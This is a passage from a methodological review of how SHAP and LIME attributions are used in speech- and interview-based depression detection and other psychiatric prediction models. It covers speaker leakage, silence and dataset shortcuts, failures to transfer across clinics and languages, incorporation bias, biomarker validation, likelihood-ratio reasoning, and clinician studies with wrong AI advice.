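An accuracy of 58.74% is poor, since labelling every DAIC-WOZ participant as not depressed would be correct about 70% of the time. Yeh and colleagues found that the network whose training and test data shared speakers could also correctly identify which of 38 people was speaking in 91% of segments. After they trained it to suppress information about identity, it still identified the speaker 67% of the time, and its accuracy on depression stayed at 94.78%. With different speakers in training and test, the same training raised accuracy on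 depression only to 62.36%.

Repeated audio may be a simpler cause of some of the inflation in the Mandarin study. Pattanayak and colleagues cut the recordings into three-second segments that overlap by half, so a random division can put the same 1.5 seconds of sound in both the training and test sets. Either way, the high scores do not apply to new patients. Pattanayak and colleagues confirmed from public code that an earlier study of English and Mandarin had divided its segments at random. They also cite an audit that found only five DAIC-WOZ studies that met minimal standards of reproducibility.

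An attribution report would probably not reveal this shortcut. Average pitch and vocal tract resonances help to identify a speaker, but researchers also study them as signs of depression. A report that credited these features would therefore look like a finding about mood, and it could still accurately describe what the model used. Researchers can detect the problem by keeping all of a speaker's segments in either the training set or the test set and measuring how far accuracy falls.

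### Recognising the recording

Even when the speakers are different, a model may use other cues in the recordings to predict the label. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite an earlier finding that models could detect Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. They looked for the same effect in five other collections by training models on the full recording, on the first second alone, and on the parts without speech.

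For depression, the researchers used the extended DAIC interviews. In 84% of these, nobody speaks during the first second, and in many of the others the only voice is the experimenter's. Models had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75 with the full recordings and between 0.66 and 0.74 with the silences. These scores are weighted towards the larger group, and only 66 of the 275 participants are depressed, so a program that labelled everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66 on data with that mix. Most of these results therefore suggest the models learned little from the speech, and only the highest hint that they learned something from the silence.

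The evidence is stronger for TORGO, a collection of speech from people with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. The two groups are almost equal in size, and silence gave a score of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the full recordings with the same features. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, so about three were in the test set.

Combining collections creates another shortcut, even if no speaker appears in both training and test. *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) shows this with a program that ignores the sound and gives everyone a score equal to the share of depressed people in their collection. Suppose there are two collections of 100 people, one with 50 depressed people and the other with 10. The 60 depressed and 140 non-depressed people form 8,400 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed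 person. The program gives the depressed person the higher score in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs and the lower score in 10 × 50 = 500. The other 3,400 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the area under the curve is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or about 0.74.

Polak and colleagues combined five real speech collections, with 590 speakers of English, Mandarin or Italian in total. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% to 52% across the collections. Predicting depression only from which collection a person came from gave an area under the curve of 0.697. Speech models could easily identify the collection, because a simple classifier did so from the sound at least 97.5% of the time.

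When all five collections were mixed in training and test, depression models scored between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on the sound features. When Polak and colleagues tested each model on a collection it had not been trained on, scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing. The unequal shares of depressed people in the collections could have caused this drop, but so could differences in language and recording task. To isolate the effect of the shares, the researchers removed people until 19% of each collection was depressed. For one set of features, the gap between the mixed and separate tests shrank from 0.21 to 0.02. Removing a similar number of people without changing the shares left the gap at 0.21.

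The name of the collection is not an input to these models, so an attribution report cannot list it. The report would instead attribute the prediction to ordinary sound features that happen to differ between a Mandarin questionnaire session and an Italian reading task.

### Can attributions find the faults?

Ghassemi and colleagues have a good reason to prefer using explanations to audit models. Unlike a doctor with one report, an auditor can check a suspicious attribution by changing the data, retraining the model and looking at thousands of cases. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has lost only some time.

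*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure. Its model reads hospital notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the next day. Some notes already contain the answer, which makes the prediction pointless. The researchers train a first model and use SHAP to find the words that contribute most to its predictions. They then hide those that also match a list of discharge terms, such as "home" and "tomorrow", and train a new model. Requiring a match keeps useful medical words in the notes, but it also limits the audit to the kind of shortcut the researchers already suspected.

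Reviewing the evidence for individual cases can reveal mistakes that an overall accuracy figure would not show. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that gives evidence for its estimate of depression risk. Clinicians who reviewed this evidence found that the system had sometimes treated the lyrics of background music as the participant's own words, or a description of someone else's depression as a personal disclosure.

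The results are less encouraging for sound features. Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for TORGO and found that the most important features measured loudness, which depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it. When they set all the recordings to the same average loudness and retrained the model, the attributions shifted to other features, but the score was still 0.83 for the full recordings and 0.92 for the silences. Correcting the plausible fault found through the attributions therefore did not remove the shortcut.

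An attribution can also suggest a shortcut that does not exist. *Feature salience* trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of the training data. In one version, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The model trained on these pictures used the watermark, since its area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. In the other two versions, the watermark appeared on half of each group or on none of the pictures. When the models were tested on watermarked pictures, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution in all three cases. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training explained no more than 3% of the variation in attribution. An auditor relying on these attributions would have concluded that all three models used the watermark, when only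 one did.

Comparing models may solve part of this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by attribution for three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. An auditor has reason to suspect a shortcut if the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is. Brightness alone should not produce this difference, because a feature that gets high attribution just for being bright should get it in all three models.

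Auditors can also look for shortcuts without using attributions. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) tests whether each recorded attribute, such as the type of scanner, helps to predict the label and whether a model can detect it in the data. An attribute that meets both conditions is a possible shortcut, and developers can find it before training. This check would flag the collection a recording came from, but it cannot test attributes that nobody recorded.

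Attributions played a limited part even in the discovery about Ellie's questions. Burdisso and colleagues suspected the interviewer's words because of published scores, and confirmed this by training models on those words alone. The keywords then showed which questions were responsible, but they came from the graph network's own output, not from a post hoc method such as SHAP. In the studies of speaker identity and combined collections, the researchers found the problem by changing the training and test data. Attributions can therefore give an auditor leads, mainly when the features have clear names, but an audit that relied on them alone would miss some of the largest faults.

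Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026) combined attributions with other checks in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, a study of E-DAIC voices. They used several methods to choose the 15 most important voice features and trained three types of model on each set. As a control, they ran the models on the voice of Ellie, the virtual interviewer, which should contain no sign of the participant's depression. As expected, most of the models did better on the participants' voices.

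A neural network using features chosen by LIME was 82% accurate on people it had not been trained on. The same type of network was 67% accurate with features chosen by SHAP, slightly worse than the 69% it would have got by calling nobody depressed. Estevez and colleagues conclude that the LIME features reflect real effects of depression, such as slower replies. That may be true of the reply times, which ranked first. But the test group had only 54 people, and 82% was the best result among 15 combinations of model and feature set, so part of LIME's advantage could be luck.

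### New clinics, languages and groups

A model may learn real signs of depression and still fail in a new setting. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* reviews 68 studies, 79% of which used controlled speaking tasks. Much of the evidence also came from testing models on the same group of people they were trained on.

Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) tested voice models across two German clinics in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*. In the team's earlier work at a hospital in Aachen, a model had distinguished patients with major depression from healthy people with an area under the curve of 0.93. When they trained models on Aachen recordings and tested them in Oldenburg, the figure was 0.63. The language and the storytelling tasks were the same in both places.

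Pauses and utterance length were related to depression in both clinics. Shimmer and jitter, tiny irregularities in the loudness and pitch of the voice, were less reliable. When telling a negative story, patients in Aachen had higher values than healthy people, while patients in Oldenburg had lower ones. Menne and colleagues blame differences in recording conditions. If a model trained in Aachen raised a patient's risk score because of high shimmer, it would also give high shimmer a positive attribution in Oldenburg. That attribution would describe the model correctly, even though patients in Oldenburg had lower shimmer than healthy people.

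Models are harder to transfer to a different language. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, so speakers have less freedom to express mood through it. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) gives this as a reason why pitch features that work in English are likely to fail in Mandarin. It also cites a study in which slower speech was related to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch speakers. When Pattanayak and colleagues trained models on English and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, two simple classifiers missed all five who were depressed. Another model found three of the five but also flagged three of the five healthy speakers.

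Some results are better. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English collections usually transferred well, with weighted F1 scores mostly above 0.7, while models trained on MODMA transferred poorly. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) compared facial data from a German clinical trial and E-DAIC. Models trained on one dataset could not predict the severity of depression in the other, but they could partly rank people by whether they were depressed. The models trained on E-DAIC often put every German participant in the same class, so a clinic would have to reset the threshold before using one.

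The choice of questionnaire can determine whether a model seems to transfer. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, tested an open-source voice model, trained on about 35,000 people, on women about 22 weeks pregnant. The model had reached an area under the curve of about 0.71 on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. On the same recordings of the pregnant women, it reached 0.510 with labels from the PHQ-8 and 0.645 with labels from a modified Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale.

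Wiley and colleagues suggest that the model detects distress. The Edinburgh scale covers crying and sadness, whereas the PHQ-8 includes tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy itself can change. This explanation is sensible, but they had not planned the comparison, and only the link with crying remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The team also trained a model on data from the pregnant women, but it failed on DAIC-WOZ. That failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the model had done no better than chance on the pregnant women either.

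Averages can also hide differences between groups in the same dataset. Compared with a program that always gave the more common answer, Estevez and colleagues' best model made 64% as many errors for women and 40% as many for men. With 24 women and 30 men in the test, the gap could be due to chance. A clinic would need a much larger test to find out, and attribution reports for individual patients would not show which group a model works worse for.

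### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Psychiatric prediction models outside speech research can also fail on new data. Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, trained models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models were accurate within the trial that supplied their training data but no better than chance in other trials. Training on several trials combined did not improve predictions for another trial. The researchers thought the trials might be too different from one another.

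Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer another explanation. The earlier models used 137 or 217 predictors and at most about 1,400 patients, so they could have fitted chance patterns instead of real ones. Hieronymus and colleagues used 33 predictors: age, sex, whether the patient received the drug, and 30 symptom ratings. They then added 104 columns of random numbers, which lowered one type of model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 0.61 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The training and test patients came from the same pool of trials, so differences between trials could not have caused the drop.

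With the 33 predictors alone, a combination of five models reached 0.68 on three trials not used to train it. Another team got similar results in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, where models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 64–66% when transferred between people with established schizophrenia and people in a first episode of psychosis. These models transfer, but they are still wrong about a third of the time.

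Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, had more success predicting the severity of depression. They started with 76 clinical and social variables from 366 inpatients and used permutation importance, an attribution for the model as a whole, to cut them to five: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood and physical complaints. The smaller model's predictions correlated with actual severity in all nine other groups they tested, with correlations ranging from 0.48 in the general population to 0.73 among hospital inpatients.

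This study is a good example of an attribution method improving a model, because the researchers tested the selected variables on new people. Everyone in the study had already received a diagnosis of depression or reported having had one, so the results are not evidence that screening works. Some of the agreement may also arise because patients supplied both the predictors and the severity score through questionnaires. But their answers do not depend on a microphone, which removes one cause of the failures in speech models.

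## In what sense could an attribution be objective evidence?

Richter and colleagues' severity model relied on patients' own answers to questionnaires. Developers of speech and video tools usually present it as an advantage that their tools don't rely on such answers, and many claim this advantage for the attributions as well as the recordings. Judging this claim requires knowing what they mean by "objective" and how strongly a finding must point to an illness to count as evidence of it.

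### The argument for objectivity

In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) argue that interviews and self-reports are affected by clinicians' biases, patients' faulty memories and underreporting caused by stigma. They instead measure 82 features of speech and language, classify people with XGBoost and explain the results with SHAP and LIME. They want such tools to give clinicians "objective and interpretable cues".

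Other papers make similar claims. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) promises "objective screening" that depends less on a single clinician's judgement. *Comparative Efficacy of MultiModal AI Methods in Screening for Major Depressive Disorder* (2025), a study of 89 people in Beijing, calls audiovisual signals objective and reports that the features with the highest attention scores match established nonverbal markers of depression. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) reports that long pauses and reduced speech dynamics ranked highest, and takes this as a sign that the model does not rely on "superficial correlations".

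Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Instruments such as microphones and cameras record the inputs.
2. A fixed mathematical rule computes the attributions, so nobody's opinion enters the calculation.
3. The features with high attributions match known signs of the disorder, such as slow or flat speech.
4. The attributions are therefore objective evidence that the patient has the disorder.

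In the DSM-5 field trials, agreement between clinicians on major depression was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that always gives the same answer for the same recording would remove one source of disagreement.

### Four meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a patient's pitch range meets them better than the attribution for her pitch does:

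| Meaning | Pitch range | Attribution for pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by an instrument | Yes, apart from the software that extracts pitch from the sound | No; software calculates it from a model |
| Repeatable | Largely, with the same task and microphone | Yes for the same recording and model, but often not after retraining |
| Independent of the observer | Yes, if everyone follows the same procedure | No, if developers choose different models or baselines |
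| Validated against an independent standard | In some studies, with mixed results | Not in the studies that make the argument |

A measurement can have the first three properties and still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is an instrument, gives repeatable results and treats every user alike. Its owner can discover the error only by comparing it with another scale.

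### What the instruments record

An audio recording doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker, but many models receive inputs that other programs have inferred from the recording. Lyberatos and colleagues include an estimate of how sarcastic a person sounds, from a separate model that is about 70% accurate. In the Beijing study, a neural network estimated facial muscle movements with a mean F1 score of 0.76. An attribution for sarcasm or frowning could therefore reflect a joke or an expression that the software misjudged.

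Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues add a larger step of interpretation in *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*. They transcribed the E-DAIC interviews and had a language model summarise them before predicting each participant's PHQ-8 score. One prompt asked for key points that might relate to "the depression of the person", whether or not the person was depressed. The researchers expect language models to give "more objective and reliable assessments" than conventional methods, but the model here predicts from a summary of what people said about themselves.

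A system can also present self-report directly as evidence. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a program that selects interview passages to support a score for each PHQ-8 symptom. For one participant's depressed mood, the program selected a passage in which the participant mentioned an earlier diagnosis and doubted that the medication was helping. This is relevant evidence, but a doctor who took a history would already have it.

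### Choices behind the fixed rule

Anyone who calculates exact Shapley values for the same recording, model and baseline will get the same numbers, but the developer chooses the model and the baseline. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) combined brain scans with clinical data in two ways, by joining the two sets of features end to end and by using a network that relates one set to the other. The SHAP values for the clinical data differed between the two versions because the models differed, since the patients and their clinical data were the same.

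Rankings can also be fairly consistent. *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* ranked 592 sound features by SHAP in four speaking tasks, and the rankings correlated at 0.955 to 0.959. The top-20 lists agreed less closely. Any two shared 13 to 18 features, and 12 features appeared in all four.

The paper presents this consistency as confirmation that the model detects meaningful signs of depression rather than noise from a particular task. The consistency does make task-specific noise less likely, but it cannot rule out a difference in recording conditions between the depressed and healthy groups.

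### Do the features match known signs?

A model that relies on the wrong signal can still match medical knowledge. The known signs of depression are broad enough to fit opposite findings. The DSM's movement symptom covers both slowing and agitation, and Lyberatos and colleagues associate a narrow pitch range with depression and greater variability with agitation or mania. A researcher could therefore find support in the literature for a high attribution to pitch in either direction.

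*Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets* calls the match between its SHAP ranking and the DSM criteria "a powerful validation" of what the model learned. The top features were words and phrases with meanings such as "lack of energy" and "lethargy". People who tweet that they have no energy are reporting a symptom, so the match follows largely from what the words mean. The paper describes the match as theoretical and leaves clinical validation to future work.

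Clinicians' ratings of the evidence have a similar limit, because they measure whether it looks plausible to clinicians rather than whether it is more common in people with depression. For example, five psychiatrists reviewed the output of *DepressionAgent* for 30 videos and rated its evidence an average of 3.65 for relevance and 3.21 for clinical utility.

Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection*, leave less room for flexible interpretation. Instead of using attributions, they write explicit rules that convert speech features into scores for DSM symptoms. For example, long pauses or slow speech raise the score for slowed movement. They tested four predictions about the direction of these associations on 64 people from DAIC-WOZ. Three features behaved as predicted and the fourth gave weaker results, but no association was statistically significant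 after correction for the number of tests. If four independent features were each equally likely to point up or down, at least three would match the predictions 31% of the time.

Older research better supports slow and flat speech as signs of depression. Estevez and colleagues draw on this research when they interpret slow replies as a sign of psychomotor retardation, the slowing of movement and thought in depression. But if flat speech is an established sign, a patient's flat speech is evidence because of the studies that established it, and it would still be evidence if the model had not used her pitch and the attribution for pitch were zero.

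### When the diagnosis depends on the predictors

A model learns to predict its labels, so its attributions inherit any flaws in those labels. For example, *Integrating explainable AI with clinical features to enhance ADHD diagnostic understanding* (Shakeel, Antoniou and Adamou, 2025) describes an XGBoost model developed using data from 786 adult assessments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at a mental health service in Yorkshire. About 39% of the assessments ended in a diagnosis.

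The model predicted the diagnosis from age, sex and the patient's scores on questionnaires and an interview. The questionnaires included Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales (CAARS), which has versions for the patient and for someone who knows them. The interview was the Diagnostic Interview for ADHD in Adults (DIVA), in which a trained clinician asks about symptoms in childhood and adulthood. SHAP ranked the DIVA score for inattention in adulthood highest.

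Shakeel and colleagues treat the CAARS as the subjective part of the assessment and the DIVA as the objective part, because a clinician rates it. But a DIVA score still depends on what the patient reports and how the clinician judges it. The researchers also recommend cut-offs from the SHAP analysis as "objective markers" for screening, such as a CAARS score above 30 or a PHQ-9 score above 18, although the CAARS and PHQ-9 are both questionnaires.

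The more serious problem is that the service used these scores to make the diagnoses. *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence* (Chen, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff collect the screening questionnaires, a clinician then conducts the DIVA, and a full psychiatric history follows to check the findings and look for other conditions that could explain them. An earlier paper about the service, *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis* (Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues, 2020), describes rules based on the knowledge of an expert in adult ADHD. The highest-priority rule was that a DIVA score below a threshold means no diagnosis.

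When a model ranks the DIVA first, the ranking therefore partly reflects how the clinic makes its decisions. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this incorporation bias, where a test looks accurate because its result helped decide who has the disease. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of 501 of the service's records, accuracy was 75% with all the scores and 65% without the DIVA. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. The ten-point difference shows how much the DIVA helps predict the clinic's decision, but not how well it detects ADHD, because the service did not diagnose these patients independently of the DIVA.

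Shakeel and colleagues checked the SHAP results against correlations and t-tests, which they call "statistical ground truthing". But these tests compare the same scores with the same diagnoses, so their results could match SHAP's even if many diagnoses were wrong. A similar overlap occurs in *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models*, where the same sound features stood out in the SHAP analysis and in correlations with PHQ-9 scores. The paper explains that the features matched because PHQ-9 scores sharply separated its depressed and healthy groups.

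The ADHD study also interprets its own SHAP plots in contradictory ways. It first says that low DIVA scores push the model towards ADHD, and calls this consistent with clinical expectations, but later says that high scores do. The later reading is almost certainly correct, since the DIVA score for adult inattention correlates positively (0.45) with the diagnosis. The mistake shows how easily people can make an attribution fit what they expect.

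The model was also less accurate than the 77% reported in the paper's abstract. The detailed test results correspond to correct answers for 34 of 60 people with an ADHD diagnosis and 77 of 97 people without one, or 111 of 157 overall (71%).

These attributions can still help researchers study the clinic. Shakeel and colleagues suggest using them to find differences in how clinicians or sites reach a diagnosis, and for that purpose it does not matter that the labels are the clinic's own decisions.

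### When the label is a questionnaire

Speech tools for depression usually avoid such direct circularity, because nobody uses a pitch measurement to fill in the PHQ-8. But many of them are trained on the self-reports that their developers criticise. Lyberatos and colleagues used four datasets that cover depression. Three of these base their labels on a cut-off score from a questionnaire that the participants completed, and only the Italian dataset has clinicians' diagnoses.

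Sadeghi and colleagues' best model predicted scores from the PHQ-8 questionnaire with an average error of 2.85 points on the 24-point scale. Agreement with the questionnaire cannot show that the model is more objective or reliable than the questionnaire.

A model can be more accurate than the questionnaire scores it was trained on. If people make random mistakes on the questionnaire, the mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, and the model may learn the underlying pattern. But errors that run in the same direction do not cancel out. If people who fear stigma understate their symptoms, the model will learn to give people like them scores that are too low. To find out whether the model is more accurate than the questionnaire, researchers need to compare both with a third standard.

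Clinicians' ratings can also create difficulties. In the Beijing study, psychiatrists had diagnosed all 51 hospital patients with major depression, but 10 of them had no current symptoms and joined the comparison group. The other 38 people came from the community, and a PHQ-9 questionnaire confirmed that they had no symptoms. The study therefore used different standards for hospital patients and volunteers.

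Researchers can avoid circularity by having clinicians diagnose everyone using the same procedure, without seeing the model's inputs or output. Following patients over time would strengthen the standard, because later events can show that an early diagnosis was wrong.

### What it takes to validate a biomarker

Medicine already has a procedure for turning a promising measurement into accepted evidence. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a biomarker as "a defined characteristic that is measured as an indicator" of normal biology, disease, or the response to a treatment or other exposure. One example is sweat chloride, which doctors use to confirm cystic fibrosis. The definition excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives.

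A 2001 definition required that a biomarker be "objectively measured". The newer definition, in FDA's *The BEST Resource* (2016), omits the word "objectively". A measurement must now be validated for a stated purpose before it is accepted.

Under the newer definition, a patient's pitch range in a set reading task could be a biomarker. Her PHQ-9 score could not, because it reports how she feels. An attribution of +0.25 for her voice is harder to classify, because it depends on the model and the comparison group as well as on her. A developer could point out that the glossary allows several measurements to form a panel, so the score from a fixed model might qualify, and perhaps its attributions too. This is reasonable, but validating the score would not validate the attributions:

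| Step | Question | Possible study of pitch range | Possible study of a voice attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical validation | Does the test measure what it should, accurately and consistently? | Record the same people with different microphones and on different days | Also retrain the model, change the baseline and compare estimates with exact Shapley values |
| Clinical validation | Does the result identify or predict the condition? | Compare it with an independent diagnosis in the kind of people the clinic will screen | Among people with the same total score, check whether depression is more common when the voice attribution is high |
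| Clinical utility | Does using the test improve health or provide useful information? | Compare patients' outcomes with and without the test | Compare outcomes when clinicians see the score alone and when they also see the attribution |

The working group notes that exploratory studies are usually not enough for validation. This applies to Lyberatos and colleagues, who call their analysis exploratory, and to the 64-person test by Länzlinger and colleagues. Researchers need to specify the test and its purpose, then collect evidence for that use.

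Evidence that supports one use of a measurement may not support another. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten extra ventricular heartbeats an hour have a higher risk of sudden death. In trials, three drugs greatly reduced these extra beats but markedly increased deaths. Even if a voice measurement could detect depression, a doctor would need separate evidence before using it to judge whether treatment was working.

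### How far should a sign move the risk?

A finding is evidence for a disorder if it is more common in people who have the disorder than in people who do not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is. For a positive test result,

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Suppose a test for a flat voice has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. If a woman's risk of depression was 10% before the test, a doctor can update it by converting the risk to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting back:

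- Odds before the test: 0.10/0.90 = 0.111
- Odds after a positive result: 0.111 × 2.8 = 0.311
- Risk after a positive result: 0.311/1.311 = 0.24, or 24%

Among 1,000 people like her, 100 have depression and 70 of them test positive. Of the 900 without depression, 225 also test positive. So 70 of the 295 people who test positive have depression, which again is 24%. The flat voice is real evidence, but about three-quarters of the people who have it are not depressed.

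Suppose a report gives the positive result and, below it, a high attribution for "flat voice". A doctor who treated these as two separate findings would multiply the odds by 2.8 again, raising them to 0.871 and the risk to about 47%, although the program had detected only one sign.

The correct rule for two findings, A and B, is:

likelihood ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among people who already have A

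If B repeats A, everyone with A also has B, whether or not they are depressed. The ratio for B is then 1/1 = 1, and the risk stays at 24%.

A doctor who hears the flat voice in a later interview has a new observation, but not a fully independent one. Suppose that among people with a positive result, the doctor would hear a flat voice in 90% of those with depression and 75% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, which raises the probability of depression from 24% to about 27%.

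Double counting can also occur inside a tool. In Länzlinger and colleagues' framework, pitch range contributes to both depressed mood and loss of interest. They chose this overlap so that noise in one feature would matter less. But their final rule, like the DSM's, requires five symptoms, and a flat voice could count as two of them. The framework currently covers only four of the nine DSM symptoms, so speech alone cannot yet satisfy the rule.

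The percentages in an attribution report divide up the model's output. They are not likelihood ratios, so they don't show how much more common each finding is in people with depression than in people without it. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* found that 70% of the studies it covered used SHAP as their main explanatory tool. It gives the example of a patient whose high risk comes from insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%) and previous treatment (18%), and describes this as actionable clinical insight. The doctor may also already know about all three from the patient.

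### Does an attribution add any information?

A sceptic can go further and argue that an attribution never adds information about the patient. Software computes it from the patient's data and the model, so once those are fixed, the attribution is the same whether or not the patient is depressed. Someone who knew the data and understood the model completely would therefore give the attribution a likelihood ratio of 1.

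This argument is correct, but no doctor is in that position. The doctor usually sees only the risk score, and two people can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose 200 people score 0.60. For 100 of them, the score comes mainly from the voice, and 45 of these people are depressed. For the other 100, it comes mainly from the face, and 75 are depressed. The score is well calibrated, since 120 of the 200 are depressed, but someone who also saw the attributions could estimate each person's risk more accurately, at 45% or 75%.

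Attributions can help in this way only if the model has not made the best use of its data. If each score already equalled the person's true risk given everything in the recording, 60% of people with a score of 0.60 would be depressed whatever their attributions were. A developer who found the difference between the two groups could also correct the scores, and the attributions would then add nothing to them. Until someone does such a study, a doctor has no figures for adjusting the risk.

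An attribution can help the doctor find new information, which is the better reply to the sceptic. The estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is similar. Laboratories calculate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. It adds nothing to those inputs, but it helps a doctor decide what to investigate. However, a doctor would be wrong to count a high creatinine level and the low filtration rate calculated from it as two independent signs of kidney disease.

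In the screening example, a high attribution for the woman's voice could lead her doctor to listen to how she speaks in the interview and ask her sister whether her speech has changed. If the sister says that she used to talk quickly and now takes a long time to answer, that is new evidence that the program did not have.

An attribution can also help explain a high score that has little to do with depression. Suppose long pauses have the same likelihood ratio of 2.8 in native speakers, but the woman is speaking her second language. If 80% of second-language speakers with depression and 65% of those without it make long pauses, the ratio for her is only 0.80/0.65, or about 1.2. Her pauses then raise a 10% risk to 12% instead of 24%. The doctor knows she learned the language as an adult, but without the attribution might not realise this matters to her score. A cold could similarly explain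 a flat voice.

An attribution can be objective evidence only if it is faithful to the model and refers to something a person can check. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* uses SHAP and LIME only to examine how much a model relies on text, facial behaviour or sound, and does not present the results as explanations of its final predictions. That limit is sensible for developers, but "sound" gives a doctor little to investigate. More detailed attributions may not help either. In *Exploring Acoustic Correlates*, the most influential features came from the sixth mel-frequency cepstral coefficient, a number describing the shape of a sound's spectrum, which a doctor cannot listen for in an interview or ask the patient's family about.

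## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

An attribution can help a clinician by prompting a useful question or by showing that a high score has a harmless cause. Researchers can test whether it does by giving clinicians cases with and without an explanation and counting how many they judge correctly. Many studies instead measure something easier, such as which format clinicians prefer.

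### Preference, trust, agreement and accuracy

| Outcome | What researchers record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation clinicians rate as clearest or most useful | Whether it would change a decision |
| Trust | How willing clinicians say they are to rely on the tool | Whether they do rely on it, and whether they should |
| Agreement | How often clinicians accept the tool's suggestion | Whether the suggestion was right |
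| Correct decisions | How often the final decision matches a reference standard | Whether patients do better |

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes trust as a willingness to rely on a system and overreliance as one possible result of trusting it too much. People may also follow a tool by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Clinicians' behaviour can differ from what they say about trust. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of professionals who score sleep recordings, cites earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it.

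Doctors can agree with a screening tool more often while making fewer correct decisions. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept or reject each result. Without explanations, they accept 64 of the 80 right results and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, rejecting the other 12. They agree with the tool 72 times and make 76 correct decisions (64 + 12). With explanations, they accept 66 right results and 14 wrong ones. Agreement rises to 80, but correct decisions fall to 72 (66 + 6).

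An experiment without any wrong advice cannot detect this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with the tool more often would also have made them more accurate.

### Early experiments with wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without a recommendation and twelve with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them poor choices. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had already scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

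Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with recommendations. The type of explanation made little difference when the advice was correct:

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules from experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

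When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the list of four features, the explanation closest to an attribution report. Their score of 0.262 was significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone, but its difference from the 0.298 they scored with wrong advice and no explanation could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice does harm, and weaker evidence that listing features makes the harm worse. The clinicians did not seem to notice a problem, since their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both when they decided alone and when they had wrong advice with a feature list.

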